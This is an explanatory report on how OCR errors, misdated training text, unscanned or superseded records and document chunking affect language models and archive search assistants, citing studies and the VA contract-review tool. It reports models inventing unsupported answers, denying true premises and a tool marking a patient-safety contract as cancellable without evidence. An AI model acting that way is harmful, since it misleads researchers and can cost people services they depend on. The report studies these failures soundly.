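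In French, where the character error rate was 6.4%, the best pairs of models agreed on more than 80% of neighbours when the lists covered the closest 5% of the vocabulary. In German, where the error rate was 24%, they reached that level only when the lists covered more than half the vocabulary. Simple models based on word counts or small networks usually changed less than BERT, then a leading type of language model. The corpora were tiny by current standards, at most 16 million characters. The overlap measures how much OCR changed a model but doesn't show whether the model became worse at any task.

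Some developers now avoid the problem by leaving out badly scanned books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. Its training text comes almost entirely from books in Harvard's libraries. They kept a Harvard book only if its OCR quality scores were above 92 both before and after automatic correction. They also discarded paragraphs under 100 characters, because these were often fragments.

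### Why random noise does so little harm

Ru and colleagues imitated the gibberish that broken web pages leave behind by adding strings of random tokens to ordinary web text. Loss rose only slightly, by about 1% when a fifth of the training text was random and 0.2% when a twentieth was. This seems to contradict the talkie result, but they left the ordinary text intact.

A model can learn to keep such strings separate from real language. Let α be the share of noise in the training text, and let the subscripts n and c stand for noise and clean text. After some opening text x, the best possible prediction for the next token w is

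$$P(w \mid x) = \frac{\alpha P_n(x)\,P_n(w \mid x) + (1-\alpha) P_c(x)\,P_c(w \mid x)}{\alpha P_n(x) + (1-\alpha) P_c(x)}$$

Ru and colleagues assume that no opening text occurs in both the noise and the clean text. For ordinary language, $P_n(x)$ is then zero, and the expression reduces to $P_c(w \mid x)$, the prediction a model would learn from clean text alone. In practice, the noise still does a little damage because a real model has limited capacity and uses some of it to fit the noise.

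OCR errors don't fit this assumption. On the invented 1974 memo, "Mr Burnell, Depot" is ordinary language, but the next characters in the transcript may be the correct "II" or the misread "11". If OCR misreads a share e of these numerals, the best prediction for the training text becomes

$$P(w \mid x) = (1-e)\,P_c(w \mid x) + e\,P_{\text{OCR}}(w \mid x)$$

where $P_{\text{OCR}}$ covers the misreadings. The model learns to write "Depot 11" about as often as the OCR software did. Nothing in the surrounding words marks the number as an error.

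Patterned noise may also do harm that doesn't appear in the loss. Ru and colleagues tested a second kind of noise, which was easier to predict because its tokens came mostly from a narrow band of the vocabulary. Loss on clean text rose less than with fully random noise. But when they used the models' internal representations to classify texts, the model trained with patterned noise averaged 69.8% accuracy on four tests, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on clean text and 71.3% for one trained with 20% random noise. The drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so this is weak evidence of harm.

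In a later study, *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some training passages with random tokens, and in other runs shuffled tokens or corrupted short stretches of text. They suspected that models trained from scratch treat noise as a pattern and use earlier corrupted tokens to predict later ones. A short warm-up on artificial sequences weakened this tendency. With 15% noise, a one-billion-parameter model given the warm-up matched the final loss of a model without it, using 49% less natural text. The warm-up also helped on clean text, so the 49% reduction overstates the effect of the noise itself.

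None of these tests used real OCR output. OCR software tends to repeat its mistakes, which gives a model a much stronger pattern to learn than random tokens do. The Polish project *Wieszcz-XIX* trained models of 47 to 349 million parameters on its pre-1918 corpus. Even the smallest predicted unseen scanned text better than two modern Polish models did. Much of this lead probably comes from familiarity with period spelling and vocabulary. Familiarity with common scanning errors would also help, but the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

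### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how a layout error might end up in the output of commercial models. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory method. In November 2022 a pseudonymous Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a published paper. According to Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on errors and fraud in science, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in other papers, most of which had authors from Iran.

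Magazinov speculated that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would join them. He also speculated that an AI model had learned the phrase and generated it for people who were producing fake papers.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found that the digitized text of two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* did run the columns together. They then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were the most likely by a clear margin. The error was still present in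 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, though these are now old models. They compared what is known of each model's training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source of the error.

This is good evidence that the columns were misread and that the models learned the phrase. It is less certain that the models learned it from the misread columns, because the phrase also has another origin. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently through mistranslation. A model could have learned it from the scans, from those papers or from both, and outsiders can't tell which without access to the training data.

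People were also slow to reject it. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its papers as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. In April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers containing the phrase. Each new paper makes the phrase look more legitimate and may enter the training text of later models.

Developers could filter out every document that contains the phrase, but this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. Filtering also works only for errors that somebody has already noticed. This one stood out because it is absurd. If OCR had turned the memo's £36,000 into £86,000, the result would look like any other budget figure.

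### Modern facts in old text

Wrong dates in training data are unusually easy to detect when a model is trained only on old text, because it should have learned nothing about later events. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal economic reforms, although its text was supposed to end in 1930. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

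Levine and colleagues describe two ways that later text can get into a collection of older documents. A modern document may have a faulty date in its catalogue record, or an old book may come from a later edition with a new introduction or footnotes, so the original publication date is correct but doesn't apply to every page. The team used software to remove documents that contained anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

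TypewriterLM, which was meant to be trained only on text from 1913 or earlier, had a similar problem. One version generated an answer saying that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a probable source, the *Journal of the House of Representatives of the United States*. In their largest collection, the date field for a book gives the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it may give the year the series began. The House journal began in 1789, so its later volumes passed a filter meant to exclude anything after 1913. A report series on mineral resources that began in 1882 was probably the source of the model's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

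The error in these cases came from dating every volume by the year its series began. The transcriptions were correct, and so were the catalogue dates, which record when a series began because librarians need to know that. The same error could happen in the ministry's archive if a developer dated each memo by the year file RW/112 was opened.

Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. They scored a model as correct on an event if it gave the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. By this standard, no model was correct on more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff. When any correct detail was enough, the highest figure was 0.9%, for talkie.

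These low rates can understate how much later text leaked into the training data, because a model that retains little of its training text will also show few signs of leaks. The best version of TypewriterLM met the strict standard for only 6.2% of events before 1913, and talkie met it for 34.5% of events before its own cutoff. The test covers well-known events, so it would also miss subtler leaks, such as modern attitudes.

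More accurate transcription can also introduce modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that vision-language models were more accurate than conventional OCR on their historical pages but tended to insert modern facts, part of a wider tendency to write text that isn't on the page. The announcement gives no count of these insertions. They are particularly hard to trace because the document is old and correctly dated. A filter for anachronisms might catch a reference to television in a book from 1890, but it would miss an invented detail that suited the period.

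Developers of historical models therefore have to choose between conventional OCR, which wastes some of the training, and a modern transcriber, which wastes less but may add false statements. Levine and colleagues are building their own OCR system for historical text and plan to transcribe the whole corpus again.

### Wrong answers matter more than misspelled questions

Fine-tuning often uses pairs of inputs and correct answers, so researchers can damage either one separately. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) did this with three older models on three tasks: judging whether a review was positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. In some runs the researchers replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers with wrong ones. In others they added typing errors to about a tenth of the words in the input. They then tested every model on clean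 text.

The results for Qwen2, a model with half a billion parameters, show the usual pattern at the highest noise level:

| Task (measure) | Clean training text | Wrong answers | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Questions (F1) | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 |

BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Wrong answers did the most damage, while typing errors made little difference and sometimes seemed to help, though the small gains may be chance. Llama-2's score on questions fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but was 73.9 with 40%, which suggests that single runs varied a good deal.

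The typing errors were also a mild test. If the 40% is the share of examples affected, as it is for wrong answers, only about 4% of all input words contained an error. More importantly, the models were trained to predict only the answers, which contained no misspellings, whereas in pretraining a model learns to predict every token, including the misread ones.

An archive's labels therefore deserve more careful checking than its running text. Suppose an archive trains a model to sort memos by department. A memo that contains "Bumell" is still a useful example if its department label is right, but the model learns something false from a perfectly transcribed memo with the wrong label.

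### How the experiments fit together

The main results are compatible once one looks at where the errors were and what the model had to do with them:

| Study | Errors in the training text | Did the model learn to predict the errors? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | OCR errors within words and sentences | Yes | 30% of normal learning efficiency |
| Ru and colleagues | Separate strings of random tokens, up to 20% | Yes, but it could tell them from language | Loss on clean text about 1% higher |
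| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Typing errors in a tenth of input words | No | Little change |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Up to 40% wrong answers | Yes | Accuracy up to 37 points lower |

The sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. The talkie tests came closer to measuring what a model can do, which can differ noticeably even when the difference in loss is small. The models also differed greatly in size. Nobody has yet trained the same model on equal amounts of random strings, typing errors and real OCR output, which would show how much of the talkie result comes from the kind of error and how much from the number of errors.

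Very large collections probably also dilute some errors. If a million other documents describe the Treasury correctly, one bad scan will hardly change what a model learns about it. But if a name occurs in only one file and is misread there, there are no correct copies elsewhere to outweigh the error.

### A language with very little text

Dilution helps least in languages with few digital texts, such as Chakma, which has about a million speakers in Bangladesh, India and Myanmar. For *Exploring Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer via Transliteration-Based MLM Fine-Tuning*, Khisa, Lia and colleagues (2025) collected 6,353 sentences from four Chakma books printed in Bangla script. They transcribed the books with Tesseract and, separately, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then corrected 4,570 sentences by hand. Tesseract misread many combined letters, and Gemini sometimes left out whole sentences.

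The researchers fine-tuned six models to fill in hidden words. They report that training on OCR text could leave a model less capable than it was before any Chakma training. The results for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, seem to support this. The model filled in 46.2% of hidden words correctly before training, but only 30.3% after training on Tesseract's OCR text.

However, those two scores come from different tests. The first is from corrected sentences and the second from OCR text, where some of the hidden words are themselves misread and almost impossible to guess. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison:

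| Text used for training and testing | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by hand | 46.2% | 73.5% |
| Tesseract | 25.8% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.7% | 28.7% |

Training on OCR text improved the accuracy of all six models, including XLM-RoBERTa. The only sign of harm was that one model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the right word, rose slightly when it was trained on Gemini's text. These results contradict the claim that OCR left models worse than before.

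OCR text was still much less useful than corrected text, with gains of three to five points for XLM-RoBERTa compared with 27. But part of that difference comes from the tests. The version trained on corrected sentences scored only 29.1% on Tesseract's text, slightly below the version trained on Tesseract's output. Measuring how much the OCR training itself hurt performance would require testing the OCR-trained models on corrected sentences, and the paper doesn't report this.

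### Searching deeds for racial covenants

A project in California shows that a model trained on noisy records can work very well if people check the labels. Many old property deeds in the United States contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made these covenants unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records. A 2021 California law requires every county to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has 24 million property records, which would take one person about 160 years of continuous work to read at a page a minute.

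In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) worked with the county on 5.2 million pages from before 1980. The scans were poor, and OCR turned "Caucasian" into strings such as "Caucian" and "Causasan". A search for fixed keywords missed some of these and also flagged innocent uses of words such as "white", which could be a surname or part of a street name.

The researchers and a contractor labelled 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and seven other counties. They used about 80% of these to fine-tune Mistral 7B, an open model, and kept 739 pages for testing. The table gives precision, the share of flagged pages that really had a covenant, and recall, the share of pages with a covenant that the method found:

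| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Fuzzy keyword search | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% |

This agrees with the fine-tuning experiments. The model's input was full of real OCR errors, but people had checked whether each page contained a covenant. The model had also been trained on the kinds of misreadings it would later process, while the general-purpose GPT-3.5 had not.

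The test was much easier than the real task in one respect, because about 70% of the test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 in the whole collection. Only about 220 test pages had no covenant and could therefore produce a false alarm. A perfect score on so few pages can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, at which the model would wrongly flag about 52,000 pages in the full collection.

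When the researchers ran the model on all 5.2 million pages, they found mistakes that the test had missed. The Santa Clara test pages all predated the 1940s, but the full collection included deeds from the 1970s with fair-housing clauses, which forbid racial discrimination. The model flagged these clauses as racial covenants because it had never seen such wording in training. Most of these false alarms had low confidence scores, so the researchers discarded results that scored below 75% or contained the phrase "fair housing". They found two errors in a random sample of 200 of the remaining results, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 96.4% to 99.7% for precision on the full collection.

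The model finds the covenant and marks it on the image of the deed, so a reviewer can read the original page instead of the OCR text. County staff check the result, and the county's lawyers must approve every redaction. The county also keeps an unredacted copy. The system found roughly 7,500 deeds with covenants, and lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 of them when the paper came out. Running the language model cost $258, compared with an estimated $1.4 million for having people read the same pages.

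These checks catch false alarms much better than omissions, because lawyers see only the deeds that the model flags. The recall figure may also be too high for the worst scans. The researchers chose many of the labelled pages by searching the OCR text for racial terms, which favours pages where the OCR got those terms right. They also left out deeds from before 1902, which are handwritten, because they found no OCR tool that could read them.

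## What happens when records are missing, superseded or cut from their context

The search for racial covenants in Santa Clara County left out the handwritten deeds from before 1902. Someone searching the results for a covenant from 1895 would find nothing, however accurately the software had transcribed the later deeds. Correcting transcription errors in an index does not help when the record that answers a question exists only on paper, when a later version has replaced the record that the search returns, or when a passage has lost the heading that ties it to its file.

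### Records outside the index

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the Treasury objected to Depot II's budget in 1974. In the invented ministry's archive, the memo is online but the Treasury letter is not. The system retrieves several depot memos, and the model finds nothing from the Treasury in them. "There is no evidence of a Treasury objection" would accurately describe those passages, but most readers would think it described the whole archive, or even what happened in 1974.

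How much an empty result means depends on how much of the archive the index covers. Suppose that the index holds a share d of the records, chosen at random, and that n records bear on the question. The chance that the index holds none of them is

$$(1-d)^n$$

| Share of records indexed | One relevant record | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
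| 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The top row is realistic because it matches the share of files that the European Parliament's Archibot can search. Suppose a historian thinks, before searching, that a particular letter is as likely to exist as not. If a perfect search of an index covering 5% of the records finds nothing, the probability that the letter exists is still 49%. If the index covered 95% of the records, the same result would reduce the probability to about 5%.

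The table's figures are too optimistic for well-documented subjects, because archives don't scan pages at random. They usually scan a whole series or none of it, so if twenty letters are in one unscanned folder, all twenty are missing.

Archives also choose which records to scan first. Historians who study digitization argue that these choices narrow the range of material people use and make poorly represented groups even less visible. Technical filters can add to the bias. Archibot's files had to pass a quality check, which may well favour clean typescript over faint carbon copies. A user who gets good answers about one subject therefore can't assume the index covers another equally well.

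For a particular question, a researcher needs to know what share of the relevant series is in the index, and perhaps which years or offices are missing. Totals for pages online don't show this. NARA's target of 500 million pages measures effort, but that total could include all of one agency's correspondence and none of another's.

### What archive assistants tell their users

Archives' online assistants give some of this information. Archibot's instructions are to ask a specific question "relating years from 1952 to 1994 and debates from 1999-2004", which helps users see that 1996, for example, falls outside both ranges. But the instructions don't give the share of files from those years that the assistant can search. A separate disclaimer, which users can show or hide, summarises how the tool works.

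Luxembourg's national library warns in small print on its chat page that the assistant is an "experimental feature" that "may give you inaccurate information". It does not warn that an answer could be correct on every point and still omit most of what the library holds on the subject. Answers from some assistants sometimes include a note that they are based only on the documents retrieved.

The publicity can give a different impression. The European Parliament announced that its archives "now speak directly to citizens", and a LinkedIn commenter praised Archibot for unlocking 2.1 million documents. In NARA training materials, the pilot assistant called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some staff. A human archivist who couldn't find the Treasury letter online might know that nobody had scanned the correspondence series, and might suggest trying the Treasury's own files.

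An assistant could do part of this if the archive indexed its catalogue along with the transcripts, since catalogues normally list files that exist only on paper. A question about the Treasury could then match the catalogue entry for the unscanned correspondence. When a search finds nothing, the assistant could also report how much of the archive it searched. Archibot, for example, could state that it found no match in 75,000 indexed files and did not search about 1.4 million others. Software could add those numbers without relying on the language model to mention them.

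### Whether models decline to answer

Even a good coverage notice won't help much if the model invents an answer instead of reporting that it found none. Researchers test for this by asking questions that the retrieved text doesn't answer.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only information in the text is that he lives in Paris. This is insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

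The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition to three sets of questions, after checking it against 115 examples that people had labelled. It agreed with the labels 93% of the time. They then compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
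| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this fall is desirable, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than abstain, especially if a question required several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident. In an archive, a search for the Treasury letter will nearly always return something related, such as the depot memos.

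Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would also lose some correct answers, since the models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options. Such correct answers are probably less common with archives, because a model is unlikely to have learned the contents of an unpublished memo. An archive could therefore set a stricter rule for when to answer than a general search engine without losing as many correct answers.

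Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from a label for whether the text was sufficient and the language model's estimate that its answer was right. The operator can choose how high the predicted risk must be before the system withholds an answer. The method raised the share of correct answers, among those given, by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Fine-tuning models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well, and the fine-tuned models still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

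The models in that study are now old, but newer tests have found related problems. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models made plausible but unsupported statements when the evidence was insufficient. Results varied more when the evidence was contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the conflict and abstained in every task, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest. Claude was also the most likely to abstain when the evidence was sufficient, so part of its success may come from general caution.

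A model can decline a question in two ways, and the difference is important for archives. It can abstain by answering that it doesn't know, or it can deny the premise by answering that the event never happened. *DeclineCraft* (2026) counted both across 14 model families. Its unanswerable questions have real answers, but only in pages that appeared after a cutoff date and that the tested systems lacked. An assistant is in a similar position when the file it needs exists only on paper.

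Without retrieval, 32.4% of responses to these questions denied the premise, compared with 13.8% when the system searched once and 17.5% when it could search repeatedly. Retrieval helped in this respect, since most models that could search declined by saying they didn't know. But even with retrieval, some responses denied the premise of questions that had answers elsewhere, and a historian could easily mistake such a denial for a finding.

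*DeclineCraft* also found that, without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy on the unanswerable questions, at 19.8%, although its training data ended before any of the relevant pages appeared. It attempted most of the questions, so it presumably got some right by guessing. A test that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones will favour a model that behaves like this.

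Detecting missing evidence is a separate skill from detecting flawed evidence. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, makes this distinction when it compares its tests with an earlier benchmark, RefusalBench. RefusalBench rewrites passages to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, then checks whether a model detects the problem. *MuninAI* tests what happens when the evidence is entirely absent. Its system can search again if the first results are inadequate, and the model that reads the documents must quote a supporting sentence or abstain.

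Requiring an assistant to quote its sources suits archives because a reader can check each quotation against the scan. This should prevent the assistant from inventing a Treasury letter. But it could still quote a real sentence from a version of a memo that the ministry had withdrawn, and the answer would pass that check.

### Why a search returns the old version

Many archives keep superseded records because drafts and amendments are evidence of how an organisation reached a decision. Suppose the ministry had retyped its memo instead of crossing out a figure. File RW/112 would then hold one version that gives Depot II £48,000 and a later one that gives it £36,000.

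A keyword search has almost no way to choose between the two versions of the memo. The question "What could Depot II spend on road repairs in 1974?" doesn't contain either sum, because the sum is what the user wants to know. The versions differ only in the sum, so BM25 scores them equally if they have the same length.

Embeddings have a similar problem. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each vector just records which words are in a text, and that each memo has n different words, of which all but one are the same. The cosine between the two vectors is then

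$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

or 0.99 for a memo of 100 words. Neural embeddings are more complicated, but the two memos would still be close together. Better matching by subject would bring up both versions more reliably without revealing which one was in force.

In *HoH*, a large test of this problem, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found sentences in which a fact had changed. They had language models write about 96,000 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They put the old and new versions of the articles into one search engine and ran their experiments on 10,000 of the questions.

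With ordinary keyword search, the top five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older documents, the share of questions with an outdated result fell to 49.5%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70.2%, presumably because newer but irrelevant documents displaced some of the correct ones. Embedding models and rerankers that found more current passages generally found more outdated ones too.

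Weighting by date would probably work even worse on a 1974 file. Two memos written a few weeks apart are now almost the same age. If the system takes the date from the computer file, it may use the scan date instead of the date the ministry issued the memo. The newest version also isn't always the one in force, since the ministry could have rejected a late draft. A historian who asks what the ministry first proposed wants the older figure.

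### One outdated passage

Since search can't reliably remove old versions, the language model has to recognise them. Ouyang and colleagues gave three models a passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, then added one outdated passage. Each passage included its last-modified date, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prefer recent information.

| Model | Correct without outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
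|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty or didn't answer. One outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers for the largest model and raised it nearly fivefold for the smallest. Irrelevant passages did far less harm. The largest model still answered 92.6% of questions correctly with six of them beside the correct passage.

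The order of the passages also had a large effect. With just one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.1% of questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newer passage last, answering 70.0% correctly, compared with 42.1% when it came first. A passage order that reduces errors from outdated passages with one model could therefore increase them after an archive switches to another.

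Models sometimes used an outdated passage even when they recognised it as outdated. Ouyang and colleagues tested separately whether models could identify the current passage as current and the old one as outdated. Llama 3.1 70B gave a wrong answer 4.2% of the time when it identified both correctly, 23.3% when it identified only the current passage, and 35.9% when it identified only the outdated one. Recognising the current passage seems to have helped the model more than recognising the outdated one.

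The most dangerous case for an archive is having a superseded record without its replacement. The models often gave a confident wrong answer when the search found only an outdated passage, but were much more likely to express uncertainty when it found neither version. If an archive has scanned the £48,000 memo but not its replacement, its assistant may do worse than if the archive had scanned neither.

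These figures come from small open models from 2024, and current systems may well handle dates better. The Wikipedia test also differs from archive use because nearly all its questions are about what is true now. Ouyang and colleagues list as a limitation that their outdated texts are earlier versions of the same articles, and so are unusually similar to the current ones. That similarity is realistic for drafts and final versions of a memo.

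### The right clause from the wrong contract

Cutting documents into chunks can make unrelated records look as similar as two drafts of the same document. A contract may name its parties once, at the top, and then call them "the Recipient" and "the Disclosing Party". A chunk from the fourth page then has no title, date or name to distinguish it from the same clause in hundreds of other contracts.

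Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often this leads a search to the wrong document. Their measure, document-level retrieval mismatch, is the share of the top k chunks that come from any document other than the right one:

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{\text{chunks from other documents}}{k}$$

In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, over 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. If the agreements were about equally long, picking chunks at random would give about 99.7%, so the search was only a little better than chance at finding the right one. Some of these errors may be unavoidable when the search retrieves many chunks, because a short agreement may not contain enough of them. That doesn't explain the errors when the first result came from the wrong agreement.

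In one such case, the question was whether an agreement with Evelozcity let the other party independently develop similar information. The relevant clause was in the index, but its chunk didn't contain the word "Evelozcity". The search returned the heading of an agreement with a different company, ROI Corporation. If the search had returned ROI Corporation's clause on independent development, the mistake would have been harder to notice, because a model could have given a sensible and well-cited answer about the wrong contract.

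Reuter and colleagues tested a simple remedy. A language model writes a summary of each document, about 150 characters long, and software puts it at the start of every chunk from that document before indexing. For the Evelozcity agreement, the summary named the company and described the agreement's purpose. The search then found the right document and one of the two passages needed for a full answer. Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch and increased the share of the correct text that the search found.

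Two legal experts helped write instructions for more detailed summaries that emphasised what made each contract distinctive, such as its subject, duration and governing law. The experts considered these summaries more informative, but overall the detailed summaries gave slightly worse results than the plain ones. In the Evelozcity case, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening lines instead of the clause.

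A likely reason is that one vector has to represent both the summary and the chunk. With 500-character chunks, a 150-character summary makes up nearly a quarter of the combined text. Because every chunk in a document gets the same summary, adding it moves them all closer to the question but also makes them more alike. Reuter and colleagues suggest that dense legal summaries might work better with larger embedding models.

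The remaining mismatch was substantial. Adding keyword search reduced it further but made the search worse at finding the exact passages. The tests covered only retrieval, so it is unclear how many wrong answers the summaries would prevent.

### Putting catalogue information back

An archive often doesn't need a model to write the summary, because its catalogue already has the details. For the 1974 memo, software could put the ministry's name, the file number, the date and the recipient at the start of each chunk. These details come from the record or a cataloguer, so there is less risk of a model inventing them. However, the software would copy a wrong catalogue date into every chunk.

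Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches*, added context to short, heavily abbreviated entries from German auction catalogues. The entries came from the Getty Provenance Index, a database that researchers use to trace art looted under the Nazis. Before indexing each entry, they added the artist, auction house, sale date and other details to its text, and stored a link to the scanned catalogue. In their example, the Fischer auction house offered an Otto Dix painting of a mother and child on 30 June 1939. The painting's description doesn't include the auction house or the date, so without the added details, a search for works sold there in 1939 could have missed it.

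Labels like these can't restore all the context lost when records are separated. Some auction entries have the note "Gegenstück z. Vor.", meaning that the item is a companion to the previous one. If the software indexes every entry separately, readers can't tell which item the note refers to, even with the correct auction house and date attached. The same problem would occur in the ministry's archive with a letter that begins "Further to my note of yesterday". To preserve these connections, the index would have to store which record came before each one.

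In legislation, a provision may depend on a definition or exception in another section. *StrucChunk* (2026) describes a system that splits legal texts between provisions and starts each chunk with the titles of its enclosing sections. One of its measures is the share of cross-references that survive chunking. This measure would be useful for archives too, since they could use it to detect damage before anyone asks a question.

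### Contracts judged by their opening pages

Some software reads only the beginning of a document and discards the rest. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used such a tool to review its contracts in 2025. That June, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published an account of the tool based on its code, its instructions and an interview with the engineer who wrote it, Sahil Lavingia. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran, and had no background in health care or government.

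A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia finished a first version of the tool on his second day. The tool used OpenAI models to extract details such as the contract's value, then decide whether the contract was "munchable", his word for one the VA could cancel. Both steps used only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica he had to use an older model the VA already had under contract. Experts pointed out that OpenAI models could take inputs more than 50 times as long.

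The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the model had an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large sum, and in others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Correct values were available in public databases, so the VA didn't need a language model for this step.

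In one contract, the model treated missing evidence as grounds for a decision. It had marked every field "not found", but it still labelled the contract munchable. Its reason began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", and it then assumed the contract was for administrative services. The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely and which the full text described as critical safety devices.

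Reading more of each contract would have helped with that case, but probably not with all the others. The model had enough text to see that some contracts were for internet service, and it flagged them because they were not direct patient care. The fault was in the instructions, which didn't define terms such as "core medical/benefits" and treated a hospital's supporting work as dispensable.

The tool also missed contracts that it should have flagged. It was instructed to flag contracts connected with diversity programmes, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such details were unlikely to be in the first few pages. A list of flagged contracts does not reveal this problem, because it omits unflagged contracts whether the tool read all of them or only their opening pages.

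How much harm the tool did is unclear. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but this doesn't show that the tool's recommendations caused the cancellations. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said that no contract was cancelled without human review and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The VA defended the project and described several rounds of review by its employees.

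The VA's inspector general later found serious errors in what the department had told Congress about its contract cancellations. The VA first reported ending contracts worth $120.9 billion, but the correct figure was $1.1 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a summary of the investigation on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about government, attributes the wrong figures to a faulty dashboard and to officials who didn't know contracting terms, so the errors are not evidence against Lavingia's tool.

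Some of those errors came from confusing contracts that had ended as planned with contracts that had been terminated. In July 2025 the VA gave Congress a list of 1,667 contracts that it had terminated or was terminating, but the inspector general found only 366 real terminations. Most of the others were orders for supplies, such as prosthetics and wheelchair ramps, that had ended as planned. Any AI system that answered questions from that list would have repeated the mistake unless it could also check the contract files.

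## How archivists establish provenance and authenticity

The VA's list of terminated contracts was an authentic record, since the department compiled it and sent it to Congress. An archivist could have confirmed where it came from, who had kept it and that nobody had altered it, but those checks would not have revealed that most of the terminations on it were false.

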